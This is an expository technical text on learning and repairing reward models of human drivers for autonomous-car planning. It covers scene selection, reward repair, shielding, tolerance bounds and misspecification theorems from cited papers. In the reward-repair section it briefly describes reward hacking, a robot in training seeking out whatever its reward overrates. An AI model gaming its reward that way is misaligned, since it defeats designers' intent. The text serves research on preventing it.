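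The program treats the engineer's weights as evidence about the right weights. It assumes she probably chose weights that produce good driving in the scenes she has looked at. If none of those scenes contained a traffic cone, many weights on avoiding cones remain plausible. The program keeps 500 plausible sets of weights, considers 64 randomly chosen scenes, and proposes the one where her next choice should reduce the uncertainty most. Here, that might be a scene with a cone beside the target lane. She revises the weights and the program repeats the calculation, which takes about four minutes.

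He and Dragan tested this on a three-lane highway with two other cars and two cones, whose positions gave about 274,000 possible scenes. When simulated engineers designed the rewards, the scenes chosen by the program led to better driving in new scenes than random scenes or the most crowded ones did. He and Dragan also asked 14 robotics experts from their own university to design rewards. Cars using the experts' rewards broke fewer driving rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, when the program had chosen the scenes. In one scene the program chose, the car crashed on a nearly empty road. He and Dragan suggest that crowded scenes were less useful because earlier designs had already dealt with crowding.

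In some of the scenes that the experts rated worst, the car broke none of the rules. In several, it narrowly avoided a collision. A search that counts only collisions would not have flagged these near misses, so it helps to show them to people along with the crashes.

The program is not guaranteed to find the scenes that matter, and it needs a realistic range of scenes to choose from. It also assumes that some set of weights works everywhere. If the engineer decides a feature is missing, she can add it, and the program reinterprets all her earlier choices using the longer list of features. The other cars in these scenes drive at constant speed and never react, so the experiments don't test a model of how people respond to the car.

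### Repairing the reward

When people prefer an action more often than the model predicts, the designer should first check whether any weights on the existing features reproduce their answers. If some do, collecting new comparisons and refitting the model may be enough. If none do, the designer needs to add a feature, because more data of the same kind will not help.

Refitting from scratch can spoil parts of the reward that were right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original reward and learn a correction to add to it. They train a policy on the current reward, pair its trajectories with those of a reference policy, and collect preferences between them. The fitting procedure discourages changes where the original reward agreed with the preferences. Where it disagreed, the procedure favors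 lowering the reward of the rejected trajectory over raising that of the chosen one. On four simulated problems, including highway traffic and insulin dosing, this method matched or beat every alternative given the same number of preferences. The preferences all came from a program that knew the true reward, so the results do not show how well the method works with preferences from real people.

The preference for lowering rewards makes sense for a robot's own reward function, because a robot in training seeks out whatever that function overrates. For a model of a driver, it can be dangerous. Suppose people prefer speeding up to keeping their speed. The designer could fix the ranking by lowering the reward for keeping speed from 1.00 to 0.69. But then braking, at 0.95, becomes the best action under the model, and the white car merges because the model predicts that the driver will slow down.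 Raising the reward for speeding up from 0.70 to 1.01 also fixes the ranking, and the model then correctly predicts that the driver will speed up. People's answers about one pair of actions don't show which correction is right, so the designer also has to ask them to compare speeding up with braking.

Preferences can also come from people who take over from a robot. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) treats each correction as evidence that the person preferred what she did to what the robot was doing. It also uses the timing of the correction to compare the robot's behaviour at different moments before she stepped in. For the lane change, a safety driver who grabs the wheel would supply both kinds of comparison without answering any questions.

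### Repairing the plan or the limit

If the learned reward is right but the plan is fragile, the planner should prepare for every driver action that the tolerance allows. It then chooses

u_R = the plan that maximises the lowest R_R over all u_H with a reward gap below 2δ.

Suppose waiting for the next gap in traffic earns the white car 0.5 if the driver keeps her speed and 0.2 in the worst allowed case. Merging now earns 0.8 if she keeps her speed and −0.6 if she speeds up. The ordinary planner merges, and the cautious planner waits.

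This planner needs a separate search for every plan it considers, because the driver's rewards depend on what the white car does. At a quarter of a second per search, comparing 20 plans takes five seconds, which is too slow for a moving car. It takes less computation to add a shield, a program that overrides the planner when its next action could become unsafe. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) presents one that accounts for all human behaviour within a bounded set. In its intersection example, the robot goes ahead if it arrives early enough that a responsible driver would only need to brake slightly. If the person arrives first, the shield makes the robot brake.

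Engineers can also do most of the work before the car drives, by training its policy against the failures. *Falsification Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* did this for a braking assistant and an adaptive cruise control. In tests, policies trained against a falsifying adversary broke the safety specification less often than policies trained with no adversary or a neural network adversary. The robot policies that He and colleagues retrained on the failures found by RIGID also became more robust. This training needs many varied failures, and Dreossi and colleagues use tables of errors to analyse the failures their toolkit finds.

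If people never take the action, the designer should limit the search rather than make the car more cautious. It is safer to limit whatever makes the action implausible, for example with a feature for jerky steering, than to lower δ until the counterexample disappears. Lowering δ is wrong because δ describes the model's error and a lower value also excludes ordinary driving. Sohani and colleagues suggest also using a limit learned from recorded driving to compute the starting conditions from which a human driver could cause a collision.

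### Searching again after a repair

Any repair to the reward invalidates the old search results, because the planner uses the reward to choose its plan. Suppose retraining raises the learned reward for speeding up from 0.70 to 1.10. The planner now predicts that the driver will speed up, so it plans for the white car to merge behind her. Braking used to be harmless, but now it puts her in the white car's path. If braking still scores 0.95, its reward gap is 0.15, so the new plan's failure threshold is 0.075, half the threshold before the repair.

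Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found in experiments that small changes in a reward function can cause large changes in behaviour. When they trained new policies on their repaired rewards for longer than during the repair, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic problems but eventually got worse in insulin dosing. Reward models for language models also need repeated searches, since adversarial training took two rounds before the attack stopped working.

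The designer also has to estimate the tolerance again, from answers that played no part in the retraining.

A change to the plan needs a new search for the same reason a change to the reward does. After a change to the limit, the old plan's worst result can only improve, but the search may still return another crash that the first one hid. The designer should keep every confirmed counterexample and replay it after each change. Replays take little time and catch repairs that bring back an old failure, but they cannot replace the new search.

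## What it means when the search finds nothing

At the tolerance of 0.1 that Sadigh and colleagues estimated, their search found no counterexample to the lane change, because crashes began only at 0.11. At most, this result supports the claim that if the white car starts from this position and follows this plan for the whole planning period, no driver who takes the best action under a reward within the tolerance δ of the learned one will make the plan fail. Even that holds only if the search found the true minimum rather than a local one.

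Once a plan has passed, a driver can make it crash only if the model underrates a crashing action by at least 2δ relative to the predicted action.

The claim does not apply to other starting positions, the new plans the car makes when it replans, or anything that happens after the period ends. Even in this one scene, it does not apply to some drivers, because the estimated tolerance covers most but not all pairs of trajectories.

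### Drivers whose mistakes cost more than the tolerance

Even a driver who isn't reckless may fall outside the allowed set because she misjudges the odds, as people did in a survey in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020). In the survey's scenario, a self-driving car waits to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver whose light is yellow. If the oncoming driver speeds up and the light turns red, she pays a $500 ticket. If she stops, she pays a fine for returning her rental car late.

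Thirty people recruited online chose between speeding up and stopping. The light turned red either 5% or 95% of the time. Some questions gave no odds, some gave the percentage, and some reported that the light had turned red for 19 of the last 380 cars. People had eight seconds for some questions and no time limit for others. Most people stopped in every condition. Stopping was the better choice at 95%, but speeding up was better at 5%, because the expected cost of a ticket was only $25.

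A noisily rational model cannot reproduce this. It gives the action with the higher expected reward the higher probability, so the most it can give the worse action is an even chance. Kwon and colleagues compared it with a risk-aware model based on cumulative prospect theory, an account from behavioural economics in which people distort both amounts and odds. A chance p gets the weight

w(p) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)^(1/k),

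where k lies between 0 and 1. With k at 0.6, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 13%, so the ticket seems to cost $67 on average instead of $25. If the late fine were $50, a driver who weighs the odds this way would stop, and one who weighs them correctly would go. The full model also rescales the weights to sum to one, which doesn't change her choice here.

They measured the fit by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted shares match the observed ones and grows as they differ more. Its logarithm averaged −5.7 for the risk-aware model and −3.3 for the noisily rational one, or divergences of about 0.003 and 0.037. The risk-aware model fitted better only when the light rarely turned red, and the two fitted equally well when it usually did.

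The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the very small p-values. The participants answered a survey instead of driving, and the significance tests seem to be based on 30 repeated fits of each model, not 30 people. The risk-aware model also has several extra parameters, which would help it fit any data. The stronger evidence is that most people chose the worse action, which the noisily rational model cannot predict with any parameter values.

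People did the same in a second task, building a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Fifty people answered online and overwhelmingly chose the stable tower. The noisily rational model's divergence was about 0.27, the same as a model predicting even odds would have if roughly 85% of people chose the stable tower. When ten people built towers with the real arm, they chose the stable one in 75% of trials. The arm using the noisily rational model often reached for the cup the person wanted, and people finished faster with the risk-aware arm.

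A tolerance can allow for some of this. The two towers differ by only one point in expected reward, so a δ above half a point would cover everyone who chose the stable one. Kwon and colleagues also found that people took the better action in 93% of trials where the expected rewards were far apart. But in the other 7% they took an action far below the best, which a small tolerance would not cover.

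The questions that Sadigh and colleagues used to estimate δ would not reveal this kind of bias. Each question shows the person two finished trajectories, so she has no odds to misjudge. She could agree with the model on all 100 questions and still act at a yellow light in a way the model did not predict. A designer who wants δ to cover risky decisions has to include questions about them.

Whether the bias is dangerous depends on what the car using the model plans to do. If a driver stops when the model predicts that she will go, a car waiting to turn left loses a little time, but a self-driving car behind her that also expects her to go might run into her. The car turning left is in danger from drivers who speed up when the light will probably turn red. Kwon and colleagues found that the risk-aware model could represent such drivers and the noisily rational model could not, but these drivers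 were simulated.

### A good fit does not guarantee a small reward error

A learned reward can predict recorded driving well and still be wrong, because two very different rewards can produce almost the same behaviour. The 2δ theorem does not rule this out. It gives the actions that can become optimal after a small change in the reward, whereas learning a reward means inferring it from behaviour.

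Suppose a driver has two options, and the dangerous one's reward is 5 lower than the safe one's. Under the noisily rational rule, she takes the dangerous option about once in 150 drives. If the gap is 8, she takes it about once in 3,000. A hundred recorded drives will probably contain no example in either case, so both gaps fit the data about equally well although they differ by 3. To cover this difference, a tolerance would have to exceed 1.5.

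The learner assumes a rule that links rewards to behaviour, usually the noisily rational one, and this rule may itself be wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much this can distort the learned reward. They measured the difference between the assumed rule and the one people really follow by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the reward error by the squared distance between the learned and the true parameters, such as the weights on the features.

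#### A tiny change with a large effect

Their first theorem covers any problem with continuous actions, any set of recordings and any divergence, however small. It shows that some human rule within that divergence of the assumed one makes the recorded actions the most probable, even though the true parameters are far from the learned ones.

Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who picks a number a between 0 and 1 and gets the reward a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ). She prefers high numbers if θ is near 1 and low numbers if θ is near 0. She picks 1, so a learner who assumes noisy rationality infers that θ is near 1. Now suppose that people are noisily rational, except that those with θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than noisy rationality predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. The best explanation of her choice is then that θ is near 0, so the learner's error is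 almost as large as it can be.

If the interval is a trillionth wide, people with a low θ land in it less than 0.1% of the time and the divergence is below 0.02, so nobody would notice the exception by watching them.

According to the theorem, the squared error is more than half of the largest possible squared distance between two parameter values. That cannot always be right, because on a range from 0 to 1, a learned value of 0.5 is at most 0.5 from the truth, so the squared error is at most a quarter. The construction does guarantee a squared error of about a quarter, which is still very large.

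Hong and colleagues doubt that anything like this happens in practice, because the bias would have to affect exactly the recorded actions and none of the neighbouring ones. A person with such a bias would have a strange preference for one exact action, as would a person with the odd reward used in the proof of the 2δ theorem.

#### A bound for smoother people

Their second theorem excludes such people by requiring strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the parameters, curves downward everywhere at a rate of at least c. If θ̃ is the learned parameter and θ* the true one, then

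E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D,

where E is the average over sets of recordings. D is the divergence between the real and the assumed rule at the true parameters, averaged over the situations that people get into.

With plenty of data, a short argument gives the same bound. A rule's misfit is the average negative log-probability it assigns to the recorded actions, and H is the misfit of the real rule with the true parameters.

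1. The learned parameters minimise the misfit of the assumed rule. Because of the curvature, its misfit at θ* is higher than this minimum by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖².
2. The misfit of the assumed rule at θ* is H + D, by the definition of the divergence.
3. The minimum is at least H, because no rule predicts people better on average than the one they follow.

The difference in step 1 is therefore at most D, which gives the bound. Hong and colleagues assume that both rules are log-concave, but this argument requires log-concavity only for the assumed rule, which the designer can inspect.

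When a noisily rational model scores whole sequences of actions by a weighted sum of features, as in the driving model, the log-probability never curves upward as the weights change. The constant c is at most the variance of any feature among the sequences to which the model gives high probability. If the recorded drivers were rarely near other cars, the collision feature hardly varied. If its standard deviation was 0.1, its variance was 0.01, so c is at most 0.01 and the bound on the squared error is at least 200 times D. A divergence of 0.02 then allows a squared error of 4, which means the collision weight could be wrong by 2.

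Rules that score single moves can break the condition altogether. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine cells in which moving up from the centre is best if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing someone move up is therefore evidence for two separate ranges of the parameter. On the road, the first second of speeding up might be ambiguous in the same way. A driver may speed up because she cares little about other cars and wants to keep her place, or because she cares a lot and wants to get clear of the merging car.

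#### Experiments with more natural mistakes

Hong and colleagues also tested mistakes that people plausibly make. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could risk falling into lava to reach a goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1. Every move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated this chance, and others cared too little about later rewards. The learner, which assumed they were noisily rational, had to infer the value of the goal from 64 candidates between 1 and 4.

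In Lunar Lander, the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. In one version of the game, the learner had to infer the pad's position from 10,000 recorded observations, choosing among 32 possibilities. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of the engines, and others had not finished training. In both games the reward error grew smoothly with the divergence, but less than proportionally. Hong and colleagues plot these results but don't give numerical values for the errors.

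Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then changed the assumed rule for how players act in steps, from a nearly perfect pilot towards this imitation. The reward error shrank as the assumed rule came closer to the way people played, and no small mismatch produced a large error.

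These experiments are encouraging, but each had only one unknown number and used the right list of features. A driver model has several weights that can compensate for one another, and it may lack a feature. Siebinga and colleagues had both problems when they fitted their driver model to German motorway traffic.

The theory adds little reassurance about the grid worlds. Hong and colleagues prove that when people have wrong beliefs about where their moves lead, the divergence is at most 2|A|R/(1 − γ)² times the error in those beliefs, where |A| is the number of actions, R the largest reward and γ the discount factor. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the multiplier is 75,000, so the bound allows a large divergence even when the error is small.

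### Why another analysis reaches the opposite conclusion

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded that very mild mistakes in the assumed rule can cause very large errors in the learned reward. They measured the distance between two reward functions by comparing how they rank all policies, where a policy is a way of acting in every situation. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated.

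Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour depends continuously on the reward, as it does under the noisily rational rule, almost opposite rewards can produce almost identical behaviour. The simplest case is two people who are nearly indifferent between options A and B. Suppose one values A above B by 0.01, and the other values B above A by 0.01. The first picks A 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%, so telling them apart would take more than 150,000 observed choices. Skalse and Abate also show that ruling out small rewards does not help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of parts that have no effect on choices.

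Such parts also make the learned reward sensitive to the discount factor. Suppose a person can go to a place directly or through a waypoint, and we add 98 to the reward for going to the waypoint and subtract 100 from the reward for the step after it. If she values the next step's reward at 98% of an immediate one, the changes cancel, since 98 − 0.98 × 100 = 0, and her behaviour stays the same. If she values it at 97%, the changes add 1 to the value of going through the waypoint, which may be enough to change her route. Changes a hundred times larger would add 100. A learner that assumes 98% when the true figure is 97% can therefore end up with a badly wrong reward, and so can one that makes a smaller mistake, if the changes are larger. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5, and so can any error about how the world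 responds to actions.

The two papers do not contradict each other, because they make different assumptions and measure different things.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards considered | Rewards with some unknown parameters, where one setting fits best | All reward functions, unless the designer restricts them |
| Reward error | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how the rewards rank policies |
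| Kind of result | Average over sets of recordings, for log-concave rules | Worst case over all the rewards considered |

Skalse and Abate object that the distance between parameters can be misleading. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it far away without changing anyone's best action, while the two nearly indifferent people have opposite rewards that are very close together. They add that real data rarely single out one best-fitting reward. But in their own worst-case analysis, a single pair of rewards is enough to make a model count as fragile, even if it does well for most people.

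Near indifference does no harm to a test based on δ, because the two people in the example have rewards within a small tolerance of each other and the search covers both. The parts of a reward that cancel are a bigger danger. The driving model of Sadigh and colleagues has five fixed features and no discount factor, so such parts cannot easily enter it, which makes it closer to the setting that Hong and colleagues studied. They can enter a reward learned by a neural network much more easily. A short list of features helps only if it can express people's true reward, and Skalse and Abate make the same point about restricting the set of rewards.

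### The same reward in another scene

Even when the search correctly finds no errors in one scene, that result may not hold in another. For example, the intersection plan failed at the same tolerance at which the lane change passed.

The tolerance δ may not carry over to new situations either. Suppose the learned weight on the collision feature is 3 for a driver whose true weight is 1. In light traffic the feature never rises above 0.05, so the learned reward is wrong by at most 0.1. In a tight merge the feature reaches 0.8 and the error is 1.6. If designers estimated δ in light traffic, it would be 16 times too small for the merge. The error is also dangerous, because this driver minds closeness much less than the model predicts. The feature hardly varied in the recordings, which made the weight hard to learn and the error look small.

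A wrong rule for how people choose can do similar damage. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a noisily rational model can describe people wrongly and still learn the right best actions exactly when their most probable action in every situation is also the best one under their true reward. The people who mostly stopped at a light that rarely turns red do not meet this condition.

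The driver who faces a $50 late fine stops although the light turns red only 5% of the time. A learner who assumes that she weighs the odds correctly can explain this only if the ticket costs her at least $1,000, because 5% of $1,000 is $50. The learned reward correctly predicts her choice at this light but fails at one that turns red half the time, where the late fine is $300. There the model puts the average cost of speeding up at $500 or more and predicts that she will stop. In fact the ticket is still $500, and with k at 0.6 she gives a 50% chance a weight of about 42%, so speeding up seems to cost her $208, less than the late fine. She speeds up, and a car that turned left on the basis of that prediction is in her way.

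Skalse and Abate also prove that a reward may fail to transfer even if the rule for how people choose is exactly right. Suppose that on a wet road, a car that brakes hard stops before the line half the time and slides past it otherwise. One driver gets a reward of 4 for stopping before the line and 0 for sliding past, and another gets the reverse. Hard braking is worth 2 on average to both, so if easing off is worth 1.5, both brake hard, and no amount of data from the wet road will distinguish them. On a dry road, the car stops before the line 90% of the time. Hard braking is now worth 3.6 to the first driver and 0.4 to the second, so the second driver eases off instead.

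The second driver is absurd, and a sensible list of features would exclude her. But the theorem covers any change in how the road responds to the driver, however small, and after such a change the learned reward can rank policies in exactly the opposite order to the true one. A change in the discount factor also makes this possible. The ambiguity is harmless if the reward is used only in the environment where it was learned, because all the rewards that fit the behaviour have the same best actions there.

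Recordings from a dry road would distinguish these two drivers. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work that reduced the ambiguity by combining data from several environments. For a car, that means recording people on wet and dry roads and in light and heavy traffic, then estimating the tolerance separately for each kind of scene where the car will rely on the model.

A designer can also make a broader claim by running the search from many starting positions. If it finds no counterexample from any of 300 positions drawn at random from the traffic the car will meet, the designer can be 95% confident that it would find one in fewer than 1% of such positions. At a quarter of a second per search, this takes 75 seconds, or about two hours with 100 random restarts for each position. The 1% bound applies only to traffic like the sample and to drivers within the tolerance, so it does not make up for a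 δ that is too small.
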